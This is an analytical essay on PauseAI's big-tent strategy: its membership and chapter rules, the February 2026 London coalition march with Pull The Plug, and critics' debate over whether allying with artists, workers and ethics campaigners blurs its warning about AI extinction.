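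People with compatible aims can also disagree about priorities. If a government offered performers a strong law against digital copies, on condition that they stopped asking for a pause, many would be sensible to accept. Those who fear extinction would get nothing from the deal. And if researchers solved alignment, members who had feared only extinction might want development to resume, while the artists would still have their original reasons to object.

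Elmore could reply that nobody has to rely on just one organisation. An actor can look to her union for a law about digital copies and still march for a pause because she is uneasy about what comes next. PauseAI US has worked roughly this way with SAG-AFTRA representatives, coordinating with the union's initiatives while trying to "add an x-risk dimension" to them. The exchange is reasonable, since the union gets support for its own campaigns and PauseAI US gets a hearing for its warning. But it is a trade between groups with different interests, which is not quite the same as the pause serving both.

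### What PauseAI asks of protesters and volunteers

PauseAI accepts the widest range of views at its protests. Its code of conduct asks protesters to make eight pledges, none of which is about what AI will do. Protesters promise to be nonviolent and respectful, follow safety guidelines, obey the law, welcome people with different backgrounds and perspectives, and report anyone who breaks the code. The promise to obey the law would usually rule out blocking the doors of a laboratory, even peacefully.

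Two of the pledges limit what protesters may say. In the "Solidarity" pledge, they agree to avoid "actions or statements that may undermine the message or reputation of the movement". The code does not define the message, so organisers could apply this strictly or hardly at all. A placard calling AI worthless hype might well undermine a movement that expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. "Action over doom" restrains people who fear extinction more, because it commits protesters to constructive dialogue and solutions in the hope of a less despairing atmosphere.

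In a longer code that covers all its events and online spaces, PauseAI tells people to "Critique ideas, not people" and to assume good faith. An artist may therefore tell another member that the fear of extinction is science fiction, but may not ridicule him for having it. Penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. Da Rui and Fournes say that every member signs a code of conduct, and that this makes the boundaries of membership clear. Those boundaries are almost entirely about behaviour. They became a public issue in 2026 when PauseAI Global, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, broke with Elmore's organisation over attacks on people's character.

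Volunteers must commit to a little more. According to PauseAI, someone from the onboarding team invites them to a one-on-one call and asks them to help a local group, start one or join a team. They also confirm a volunteer agreement, according to PauseAI's *Join the Operations Team*. Those who handle personal data must also sign a confidentiality agreement, according to PauseAI's privacy information. These steps help the group find reliable people, whatever they think about extinction.

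PauseAI lets its members use AI but does not require it, so each team can follow the custom of its own trade. The operations team, which maintains the website, is happy to use language models to speed up its programming. On a 2024 version of the website, PauseAI described an Artist Team that made visual material "Of course without using AI art".

Volunteers do not decide what PauseAI demands. According to PauseAI, a paid executive team sets the strategy and a board approves it. An invitation-only advisory council of experienced volunteers meets every month and follows a rule of "disagree and commit", which means that members can argue against a proposal but respect the executives' decision once it is made. Nothing in this arrangement gives ordinary members a vote on strategy. Even if thousands of artists joined, they could not vote to replace the demand for a pause with one for a copyright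 law.

### What spokespeople and chapters must accept

Belief starts to matter when someone speaks for PauseAI. Any spokesperson should be able to explain all ten of the *Core Positions* "clearly and confidently". One is that companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things as well as people can) or superintelligence within a decade. Another is that building it before solving alignment would be "an existential or civilisation-scale threat".

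PauseAI's messaging guide sets a shorter minimum for every representative. They must be able to tell anyone, "from a journalist to a neighbour", that AI is already powerful and quickly becoming more so, that there may be less than a decade left to act, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The guide suggests wording that even someone who doubts the companies' predictions could honestly use. For example, when describing how soon the companies expect to succeed, a representative can add, "If they're even half right, we need to act now."

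People can explain a claim without believing it. But PauseAI says the *Core Positions* "define what we believe", and a spokesperson who dismissed the risk of extinction would probably struggle in interviews. The mention of neighbours also makes it hard to tell who counts as a representative, since volunteers who hand out flyers talk to neighbours too.

Every chapter must adopt the *Core Positions* outright, as part of what PauseAI calls the "Sandbox Floor", the minimum that all chapters share. The eighth position matters most for the policy of welcoming every reason to pause AI. In it, PauseAI accepts that disinformation, bias and job displacement are genuine risks and says that the speed of AI progress makes them worse. It adds that addressing only today's harms, without considering the direction of progress, "would be a fundamental error".

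AI ethics campaigners can welcome the first half of this position, but those who regard future catastrophe as a distraction from present harm would disagree with the second. Every chapter must also say that AI is "not just a speculative bubble" and that its progress shows no sign of reaching a ceiling. Some critics think the industry exaggerates what its products can do. They can march, become members and design posters for PauseAI, but they could not lead a chapter without endorsing claims they think are false. None of the ten positions mentions copyright or water.

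The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global also has a narrow formal purpose, which PauseAI gives on its legal page as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". A campaign about artists' royalties would fit that purpose only as a means of reducing those risks.

PauseAI also sets practical requirements for its chapters. An informal local group mainly needs approval from the national lead or PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources and appear on the website. A national chapter needs a signed memorandum of understanding, approved versions of the foundational documents, a national lead and a communications lead. Each month it should collect at least twenty signatures for PauseAI's statement and recruit between five and twenty new people, depending on its size. It should also hold a public protest every quarter. These are targets, and PauseAI makes allowances for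 circumstances, but a chapter that misses them for three months without getting in touch may go back to being an informal community.

### How PauseAI keeps its chapters together

Da Rui and Fournes want such rules partly to prevent "Capture/drift", in which outsiders or new members pull the movement away from its mission as it grows. They would look for chapters whose messages no longer match the core values, and for entryism, where an organised group joins another to take it over. PauseAI's big-tent policy makes both more likely, because it brings in people who care more about something else.

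PauseAI protects its shared positions mainly through its federation, whose rules it put in writing in a charter in March 2026. Chapters run their own campaigns but share PauseAI's values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. This leaves plenty of room for other concerns. PauseAI France, for example, brought six partner organisations into its 2026 campaign about jobs and collected more than seventy testimonies. The campaign was acceptable because it used employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. A chapter that campaigned only about jobs and told the public to forget about extinction would contradict the *Core Positions*.

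PauseAI Global could then revoke the chapter's brand licence, which lets it use the PauseAI name. This is meant to stop a chapter that has changed its mission from still speaking as PauseAI. In mid-2026, PauseAI Global was also arranging to take ownership of the web domains and social media channels chapters use, so that it could withdraw those too, but it had not finished. Until it does, a chapter that loses its licence might be able to keep its followers and continue under another name.

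Da Rui and Fournes call drift "reversible by design" because of these powers, which seems optimistic for a large chapter. PauseAI Global could stop a chapter with its own staff and paying members from using its name, but it could not make those members stay with PauseAI. Revoking the licence is probably most useful as a threat, or against a small group that has just begun to drift. Da Rui and Fournes say they do not want to use their powers to micromanage chapters.

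PauseAI's press rules address a more everyday risk, that a newspaper will print a local volunteer's improvised remarks as PauseAI's position. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and important or national requests go to PauseAI's communications director. A co-lead of PauseAI Germany said that local groups there contact the co-lead when they get a big enough request, and the co-lead then contacts PauseAI Global. This should keep official statements consistent, though reporters can still ask people at a march why they came.

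Members' varied backgrounds can also protect the movement, because some may spot a problem sooner than someone who has only studied AI. A director of PauseAI Australia recalled presenting a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines at a meeting of national chapters. The guidelines would have covered how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could exploit such a scheme to look responsible, and gave examples of greenwashing, in which businesses make themselves seem greener than they are.

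Chapters also influence who joins by how they present themselves. PauseAI UK describes itself as focused on the risks of future AI, which, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, "naturally funnels people concerned about those risks into our ranks". The local guide has organisers talk to unions about automation and to climate groups about energy. Its sample email to university professors describes PauseAI as working to curb "dangerous and unethical misuses" of advanced AI and mentions a pause only in the organisation's name. A student who signed up after reading it could reasonably expect a discussion group about AI policy, and might learn only at the first meeting that members are supposed to want a pause.

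## What happened when artists, workers and AI ethics campaigners marched with PauseAI?

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, and some of them then met in a Bloomsbury church to discuss what worried them about AI. PauseAI UK had organised the march with groups that campaign mainly about AI already in use. On its sign-up page, PauseAI called it the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". PauseAI already let individuals join whatever their reason for wanting a pause, and at this march it also shared a route and a stage with organisations that had their own aims.

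### The partners and their demands

The main partner was Pull The Plug. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the most detailed news report of the day, the group was only a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Despite its name, the group says on its website, "We're not pulling the plug on AI", and grants that AI is helpful for spell checks and DIY tips. It objects to a handful of billionaires making decisions for everyone else. Its complaints include lost jobs, the unpaid copying of artists' work, teenagers who confide in chatbots, and discrimination by AI that the police and courts already use. It also mentions experts who fear that AI could go rogue once essential infrastructure depends on it, so it does not dismiss PauseAI's main worry.

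Assemble, another of the organisers, promotes citizens' assemblies. Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report on the march, lists two more supporters: Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Black Sox, which works for global equity for Africa and the Global South. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres around Britain that weekend, also supported the march.

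PauseAI UK deliberately stayed separate from the groups it marched with. Miller, its director, wrote that he had found Pull The Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but had kept the two brands distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay on the risks of future AI. People could sign up through either group, and their sign-up pages listed different demands.

On its page, PauseAI demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support "a pause in principle". This meant promising to stop if every other company and country also stopped and independent auditors confirmed it. PauseAI said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter he would support such a pause, so of the three leading companies, only the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had yet to do so. The demand was modest, since an executive could make the promise and keep training models until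 everyone else stopped. PauseAI presented it as a first step towards a treaty.

In the sign-up form for its *March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug addressed the British government instead, asking ministers to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random, hears from experts, discusses a question and reaches a conclusion. Climate campaigners and others have asked for such assemblies before, but Transformer notes that they have rarely made much headway.

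The two demands do not conflict, but one could be met without advancing the other. An assembly might vote to keep chatbots out of schools and say nothing about frontier training. It might even decide that Britain needs more powerful AI. Pull The Plug would then have to accept the result or give up its principle, while PauseAI would have to oppose a decision that its partner had campaigned to make binding.

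Two days after the march, the coalition published a statement containing both demands. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises it as a call for AI "to be made safe, and democratically controlled by the public". PauseAI could easily sign this, since safety and democratic control are its two conditions for ending a pause. But the statement's passage about a global pause on frontier research closely follows the description of PauseAI UK in PauseAI's (2026) press release from the day of the march. The partners seem to have listed their separate demands without adopting each other's.

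### Who came, and what they wanted

Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She said AI was scraping the work of people like her, regurgitating it and replacing them. Her friend thought a time might come when people no longer had to make such work, and the group worried about what this would do to humanity. A pause would do little about past scraping, but it is relevant to the friend's worry about where AI is heading.

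A musician called Andy suggested licensing AI so that people could use it only for purposes the authorities considered legitimate. Several others thought people mostly use AI for frivolous things, such as making memes. They feared the tools would damage people's ability to think and doubted the benefits would ever be worth it. These marchers wanted more than PauseAI does, since the permits it proposes would apply to AI developers, not users.

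Many people brought up data centres and the water they use. Others resembled PauseAI's traditional supporters. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but found the speed of progress alarming. He worried most about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. "I'm not a luddite," he told the reporter, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

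In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), another marcher, a volunteer who described herself as a mother and a creative worker, similarly wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology". She relies on technology for her job and thought many of the marchers were imagining tools that would expand human creativity. A passing lawyer told her that he used AI every day to draft documents and admitted that it sometimes wrote better than he did. He was worried about his job but not angry.

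She was only partly right about the placards. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), an account by someone who wants a pause but is otherwise optimistic about AI, mentions an obscene sign cursing AI. By the same account, about half of the placards carried messages like PauseAI's, such as "if you can't steer, don't race". That message suits someone who wants the technology to arrive safely. A third of the placards belonged to Pull The Plug, and some of these just showed a sad-looking electrical socket. Organisers gave out at least some of the placards, so the homemade signs are a better guide to what people thought.

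The marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though it had dominated the week's headlines and the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about it. That was encouraging for PauseAI, which wants to reach voters who do not follow AI news.

### The speeches and chants

Outside Google DeepMind, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." This is looser than what PauseAI asks for, since both people who want fewer AI features on their phones and people who want an international treaty to stop frontier training can agree with it. Fournes did not otherwise soften the message much. According to Real Media, Fournes encouraged whistleblowers and wants the public to see working in AI as antisocial.

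Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons. She compared the present to the early days of nuclear weapons and argued that countries can choose to coordinate, which is a natural argument for a treaty. This was a shrewd subject for a mixed crowd. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to research cited by Transformer.

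Some of the guest speakers had little to say about frontier AI. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a case against Apple worth £1.5 billion to 36 million App Store customers, argued that governments should audit the algorithms of digital platforms and punish companies that cause harm. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said that the developers of 140 planned data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts of electricity, more than the whole country's peak use of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. Developers do not build everything they apply for, so actual demand will be lower, but the requests explain why people near the sites are worried.

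A marcher who commented on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* remembered a speaker outside Google enthusing about Merlin, an AI app that recognises birds by their song. The commenter, a keen birdwatcher, was appalled, believing that people should learn birdsong from recordings and from old men in bird hides. Merlin is a narrow system of the sort PauseAI does not want to stop, so the speaker's view was closer to PauseAI's policy than the birdwatcher's was.

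Between speeches, the host asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Some marchers chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", which sums up PauseAI's case. Others chanted "Stop the slop!", using a slang term for low-quality text and pictures made with AI. That complaint is somewhat at odds with PauseAI's warning that AI is already powerful and quickly becoming more so. One chant told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. A marcher near the front who wanted more about superintelligence started a chant about everyone dying if anyone builds it, and some people joined in.

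Accounts differ on how much the crowd heard about extinction. Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. But a marcher who commented on the strategy post by da Rui and Fournes complained that a PauseAI representative's speech never mentioned it. Both may be right, since PauseAI had more than one speaker. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* reports a few references to extinction, but says that a general left-wing hostility to big technology companies seemed to overshadow them.

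One marcher, sayyesdono, had the opposite complaint and thought the speakers were too impressed by AI. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono objected to "doomer" rhetoric about artificial general intelligence and to speakers who treated AI as a transformative technology that could be great with some moderation. PauseAI's position does combine fear of AI with high hopes for it, and a critic who thinks the industry exaggerates will dislike both.

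### How many people marched

Transformer reported an estimated 300 people at the march's peak, and Pull The Plug put the total for the day at 500, including the assembly. Both figures could be correct, because people joined and left along the way. The assembly can explain only a little of the difference, since it had roughly a hundred people, at a dozen or so tables of about eight, and many of them had presumably marched. For 500 to be right, a lot of people must have come for only part of the route.

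Most other estimates are close to the lower figure, so 300 is the best figure to use. PauseAI said more than 300, Real Media said a couple of hundred, and *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* gives a guess of 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. The volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports.

This was small for a London march but large for PauseAI. In May 2024 it held protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul, as Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported. They included one outside the British government's technology department. The figures for its main protests are:

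| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | A handful |
| Up to April 2024 | Largest so far, as its founder recalled | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen, or about 60 by another count |
| February 2026 | Coalition march, London | About 300 at the peak |
| November 2026 | Rally, London | About 1,000 according to PauseAI; "hundreds" according to Anadolu Ajansı |

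Attendance jumped between 2025 and February 2026 partly because the partners brought their own supporters, and it is unclear how many of the marchers came through PauseAI. Its sign-up page showed 92 people going. One marcher guessed from sign-ups that Pull The Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, whereas PauseAI UK has said the two groups had equal numbers. On those estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 of the 300 marchers. Either figure is more than it drew the summer before, so its own support had grown too.

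PauseAI described the march as the largest ever focused specifically on AI. The American actors' and writers' strikes of 2023 involved far more people, but they were only partly about AI.

### Did the assembly agree on a pause?

Da Rui and Fournes write of the meeting in the church that people who had joined because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If this is true, it would be good evidence for PauseAI's big-tent policy, because it would show that people who come for other reasons can end up wanting a pause without being pressured.

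According to two people who took part, participants there sat around tables and discussed, with a facilitator's help, what worried them about AI and what should be done about it. Each table chose someone to report to the room, and at the end one person summarised all the reports. At the table described in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that the only thing everyone could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp. Extinction came first in the final summary, but as one item in a long list.

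The second participant, who had complained about PauseAI's speech, replied to da Rui and Fournes that people had not converged on anything and that probably nobody had changed their mind. Several people already believed in the risk of extinction when they arrived, and had mentioned it at their tables. The participant added that the organisers had agreed beforehand to make the pause the march's official demand, and suspected that da Rui and Fournes had mixed up the order of events. That does not fully account for what happened either, since Pull The Plug's sign-up form had not mentioned a pause.

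Neither participant could have heard every table. But both worried about extinction and sympathized with PauseAI, so they had no obvious reason to play down an agreement they would have liked. Da Rui co-hosted PauseAI's side of the event and may have heard conversations they missed. But she and Fournes do not mention a vote or quote anyone who came to support the pause, and their claim appears in an appeal for funds. On this evidence, the claim is probably wrong about the assembly as a whole, though it may be true of a few people.

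The partners described the assembly differently. Real Media reported that dozens of people had developed a strategy for action and movement-building, which Pull The Plug would promote over the following months. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer remembered hot vegan food and a discussion of fears, hopes and safeguards. Neither said that the assembly had agreed on a pause.

However, the volunteer wrote of the march as a whole, "We were asking for a pause." This gives PauseAI some support, because she was mainly concerned about nature, creativity and control of the technology. But she wanted a pause long enough "for people to decide together what we are building". Her pause could end once the public had decided, while PauseAI's would continue until researchers also knew how to make the most powerful systems safe, which might take decades.

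Even a unanimous vote would have been weak evidence of public opinion, since everyone in the room had chosen to come to a protest about AI. The meeting may have been more useful for helping strangers from different movements get to know each other. Lurken had told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that campaigners did not have to treat present and future harms as competing concerns, and people at some of the tables seem to have managed that.

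### Jobs and trade unions

PauseAI also sought support from people worried about work through "AI is not just coming for your job", its second campaign across several countries. The title tells them that they are right to worry and that there is something worse to come. Da Rui and Fournes hold up France as the best example of the campaign. Besides recruiting six partner organisations and collecting testimonies, PauseAI France did the following:

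- It ran a public survey, which the newspaper Le Monde reported.
- It published an opinion piece in the magazine Le Nouvel Obs.
- It held demonstrations in three French cities at the same time.
- It got people to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, using Activoice, a tool that lets someone write to a politician in under a minute.

This was a lot of activity for one national chapter. The emails suggest that the campaign reached well beyond its paying members, although one person can send several. Da Rui and Fournes give no attendance figures for the demonstrations. They do not name the six partners, so it is unclear whether any was a trade union. They also do not say how many people who came because of their jobs later took an interest in extinction, which PauseAI would need to know to judge whether the campaign worked.

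Unions were not prominent in the London march either. Teachers, artists, programmers and writers talked about their livelihoods there, but the reports named no union among the organisers and supporters. A union could bring far more people than PauseAI can recruit one at a time, but it would also have its own priorities. Its leaders might prefer a good agreement with employers to a treaty on frontier training.

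PauseAI's name appears alongside several American unions on the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The signatories listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions. They also include PauseAI Spain and "Pause AI", though it is unclear from the list which organisation the second name refers to. These are two names among hundreds, and their presence is not evidence that PauseAI drafted the declaration or persuaded the unions to sign it.

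The signatories show the political breadth that PauseAI wants. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did evangelical leaders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The principles cover human control of AI, concentrated power, children and relationships, personal liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm.

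This breadth was possible partly because signatories did not have to ask for a halt to frontier training. The closest principle in the poll would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Under that rule, a company could train its next model as long as nobody expected it to be superintelligent. A union that signed therefore agreed with PauseAI about the most dangerous systems, but not necessarily about when to stop AI development.

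In the poll of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, 69% agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. The institute also reported that 80% preferred its overall vision to a rival one. That figure is less informative, because the institute's vision combined human control with privacy, protection for children and several other popular things, while the rival vision offered fast progress and few rules.

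### Marches after February

On 11 July 2026, campaigners marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's under the name Stop the AI Race. Supporters expected nurses, artists and climate campaigners to take part. The organisers demanded that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. PauseAI UK had made a very similar demand in February, but it is unclear what part PauseAI or PauseAI US played in the march.

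The writer Sloan (2026) explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that this precise demand was the reason for going. Sloan would have stayed at home if the march had been about the diffuse idea of "AI BAD". A coalition can lose people by being vague as well as by being strict. PauseAI's separate demand in London gave such people something definite to support, though they still had to march beside the other groups' placards, whatever the message.

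PauseAI UK called its next big London protest the "March Against AI Extinction", a name hard to mistake for a general complaint about technology. Miller announced the march for 21 November and predicted that it would be the world's largest demonstration for AI safety "by a substantial margin". If PauseAI's count of about 1,000 is right, the march was more than three times the size of the February one. Pull The Plug helped to organise the separate London march two weeks later. The two groups may well have stayed on good terms, but they did not make the autumn march a joint annual event.

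The November turnout suggests that PauseAI can draw a crowd without playing down extinction. It is weaker evidence that a narrow message draws more people than a coalition does, because public attention to AI risk had risen sharply after Coxon's resignation in September, and a coalition march in November might have been bigger still.

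## Does a broad coalition weaken the warning about extinction?

Before the February march, Joseph Miller asked other AI safety campaigners online what they thought of protesting beside Pull The Plug. In his experience, the vast majority liked big-tent protests in theory but had misgivings once they had to work with groups that did not emphasise existential risk. Several replies supported this. People had much the same argument on the EA Forum, and again under the strategy post that da Rui and Fournes published in mid-2026. Many of the critics fear extinction themselves and want something like PauseAI to succeed, but doubt that it can keep its message intact in such a broad coalition.

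### Would other complaints blur the message?

The longest objection to Miller's plan treats the whole problem as one of communication. According to this reply, campaigners have to get people to understand five things:

- AI models are steadily becoming more capable.
- The companies really are aiming at superintelligence.
- They are also trying to build AI that improves itself, and look increasingly likely to succeed.
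- Nobody has a reliable science of controlling such systems or shaping what they want.
- Companies and countries are competing, so slowing down takes international coordination.

The commenter called these points "slippery". Even people at AI companies tend to imagine a much more competent version of today's chatbots, when they should imagine a system that could automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents. A speech about chatbots that copy novels or write bad essays presumably makes this mistake easier to make.

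The commenter also thought that the policies that would help are radical, such as barring private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) or negotiating an international pause with China. In the commenter's view, politicians will consider such policies only if they understand the danger fairly accurately. The commenter would have felt differently about coalitions if good, politically feasible policies already existed and only lacked supporters.

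The commenter was responding to Miller's remark that most people he had spoken to wanted to use the many other concerns about AI "as a force multiplier on shared policy goals". Miller had admitted his evidence was anecdotal. He was also relying on PauseAI's separate branding to protect its message.

Miller thinks the movement needs more people, while his critic thinks it needs people who understand more. PauseAI's experience in Brussels supports Miller a little, since Saskia Bricmont already agreed with the group and asked for public support. But she was speaking at PauseAI's own conference, and most politicians probably don't agree with the group yet.

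Separate branding only partly solves the problem. It lets PauseAI decide what its own website and placards say, but a bystander watching a march has not read either group's sign-up page. It also cannot help if PauseAI's own speakers leave out extinction. One marcher complained that a speaker did so in February.

Miller had made his remark about a force multiplier to another reader, who doubted that most AI safety campaigners favour coalitions and mentioned a fear of "conflationary alliances backfiring". A conflationary alliance is one held together by a word or demand that its members understand differently. The vagueness helps the alliance grow because people who want different things can support the same slogan, but it causes trouble when somebody has to turn the slogan into law. Suppose a minister delayed the use of chatbots in schools by six months and called it a pause on AI. Some of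 the February marchers would have been satisfied, and PauseAI would have had to explain to the minister, and perhaps to its own partners, that it meant something else. The reader thought such an alliance had already backfired to some extent under the Trump administration, but didn't say how.

PauseAI is less exposed to this than a group that asks for "safe AI", because it asks for an international treaty against training the most powerful systems, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The coalition's joint statement in March kept the partners' demands separate, so readers could see where they differed. But Fournes's line that everyone at the march had reached the same conclusion, "slow down", was much closer to a conflationary slogan.

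Some evidence on whether one worry about AI drives out another comes from research into the opposite complaint. AI ethics campaigners have often said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

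Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks does not necessarily make people pay less attention to current ones. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes more generally that people should usually assume claims of distraction are false. He adds that Hoes had described fears of extinction as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would have worked against the result.

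This is good news for a coalition's ethics campaigners, who can march with PauseAI without much fear that it will make the public forget about bias. It helps Miller's case much less, because his critics fear that present harms will draw attention away from extinction, and people who already worry more about present harms might well give them the rest of their attention.

A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, comes closer to their question. In March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, eleven in all. Reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This is likely because people can see how an armed machine might kill them, whereas the word "extinction" doesn't explain how they would die. On this evidence, Irina Tavera's speech about autonomous weapons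 may have done more to spread PauseAI's central worry than a speech about extinction would have.

The finding does not refute the critic who replied to Miller at greatest length, however, because that critic objected only to raising present-day harms that lack a "through-line" to the problem of controlling AI. Weapons have that connection, but copyright and water use mostly do not. Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences understand a warning about superintelligence less well after hearing from an illustrator and a data-centre campaigner.

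### Would a coalition campaign for the wrong policies?

Matrice, a critic on the EA Forum, thinks PauseAI copies the outward form of movements such as climate activism without understanding how they work. In Matrice's view, PauseAI's members are trying to unite all opponents of AI, including "neo-Luddites", AI ethicists, environmentalists and copyright lobbyists. But governments could restrict AI in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with extinction. A coalition that understands little about political strategy might therefore put its effort into restricting image generators.

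It could also make matters worse. Matrice's example is copyright. If developers had to pay for everything they trained on, the largest companies could afford it, and they were already negotiating with the big rights holders. Some rights holders were building their own AI, such as Adobe's image generator Firefly. Independent groups such as EleutherAI, which studies AI in the open, depend on freely available datasets and would suffer most. The rule would leave the field to Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, Google, and Meta.

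One forum member replied that the public already wants AI to slow down. Another, gw, pointed out that people can want this for reasons other than existential risk. The first also described meeting the head of an Australian voice actors' association and agreeing on many things, including the need for a government AI safety institute. Matrice welcomed allies who accept the existential risk argument, but remained extremely sceptical of the copyright lobby.

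Another reply was that PauseAI asks only for a pause, "which will help all anti-AI causes". Matrice answered that stopping the largest language models would do almost nothing for people with worries other than extinction, and that stopping anything smaller would barely reduce the risk of extinction. Matrice's first point is roughly right for complaints about existing AI, such as deepfakes.

The second half is harder to defend now. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that local opposition held up more than $156 billion of data-centre construction in the United States in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

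Those protesters mostly object to water bills, electricity prices and noise, but frontier companies need data centres for training. As the essay puts it, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." How useful they are to PauseAI depends on whether the companies can build elsewhere, since blocking a site in Pennsylvania does little if the same chips end up in Texas.

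PauseAI's history gives Matrice some support, because its 2024 proposal included a ban on training with copyrighted material. The movement has since narrowed its campaign to a single demand for a treaty. Nobody has shown that its allies pulled it towards image generators or any other side issue.

Pull The Plug, one of PauseAI's partners, demands that citizens' assemblies make binding decisions on AI. One person who replied to Miller expected this to be a disaster, since much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Someone else answered that assembly members are paid for the time they spend learning about the subject, and usually come to reasonable conclusions. That answers the objection about ignorance, but a well-informed assembly might still vote for more powerful AI.

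Campaigns about particular harms can win. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab gives the example of cities such as San Francisco that banned facial recognition. But it called such victories "disparate and localized" and thought that nobody had yet joined them into a general demand, as the climate movement did with its own scattered concerns. A ban on facial recognition also doesn't restrict the training of frontier models.

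In the essay, the entrepreneur is more hopeful that a narrow grievance can grow into broad regulation. The example is Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram's algorithm had pushed harmful content to her. Her father went public, and a coroner recorded the negative effects of online content as part of the cause of her death. The debate moved from individual children to the design of the platforms, and the resulting Online Safety Act covers far more than the original complaint. Ministers have since extended it to chatbots. The entrepreneur wants the public to make an issue impossible to ignore and experts to write the rules, which is close to how PauseAI divides the work with policy groups.

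The example shows that a law can extend well beyond the case that prompted it, but this one extended only to more kinds of harmful online content. Moving from a law about chatbots and children to a treaty on training runs would be a much bigger change, and somebody would have to keep campaigning for it after the parents had got the law they wanted.

### Could somebody else take over the movement?

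A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post, Tsvi, relayed a concern from a group chat whose members seemed hostile to stopping AI research. Tsvi favours campaigning for a stop and did not think the concern outweighed the benefits, but found it interesting and important enough to repeat.

According to the chat, campaigners against AI are gathering "a big blob of social/political will" without being very good at politics. When nobody skilled controls that kind of will, skilled political actors soon take it over and use it for their own ends, and the campaigners' original goal of a treaty makes little difference.

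Tsvi's historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency meant to protect the public from the railway companies. By Tsvi's hedged account, the railways may have ended up using it to suppress competition. The AI companies could do something similar:

1. They set up a sham body for industry self-regulation.
2. They get it a place on the panel that decides which AI research to allow.
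3. The panel forbids everyone else's research, and the companies carry on with their own.
4. If governments do sign a treaty, the companies obtain an exemption for "alignment research" or international safety work.

The result would be unfair and would not remove the danger. Tsvi added that PauseAI can keep saying it wants to stop all frontier AI, not just American AI, but the wider public it has stirred up may not care about the distinction. "Do not conquer what you cannot defend," Tsvi concluded.

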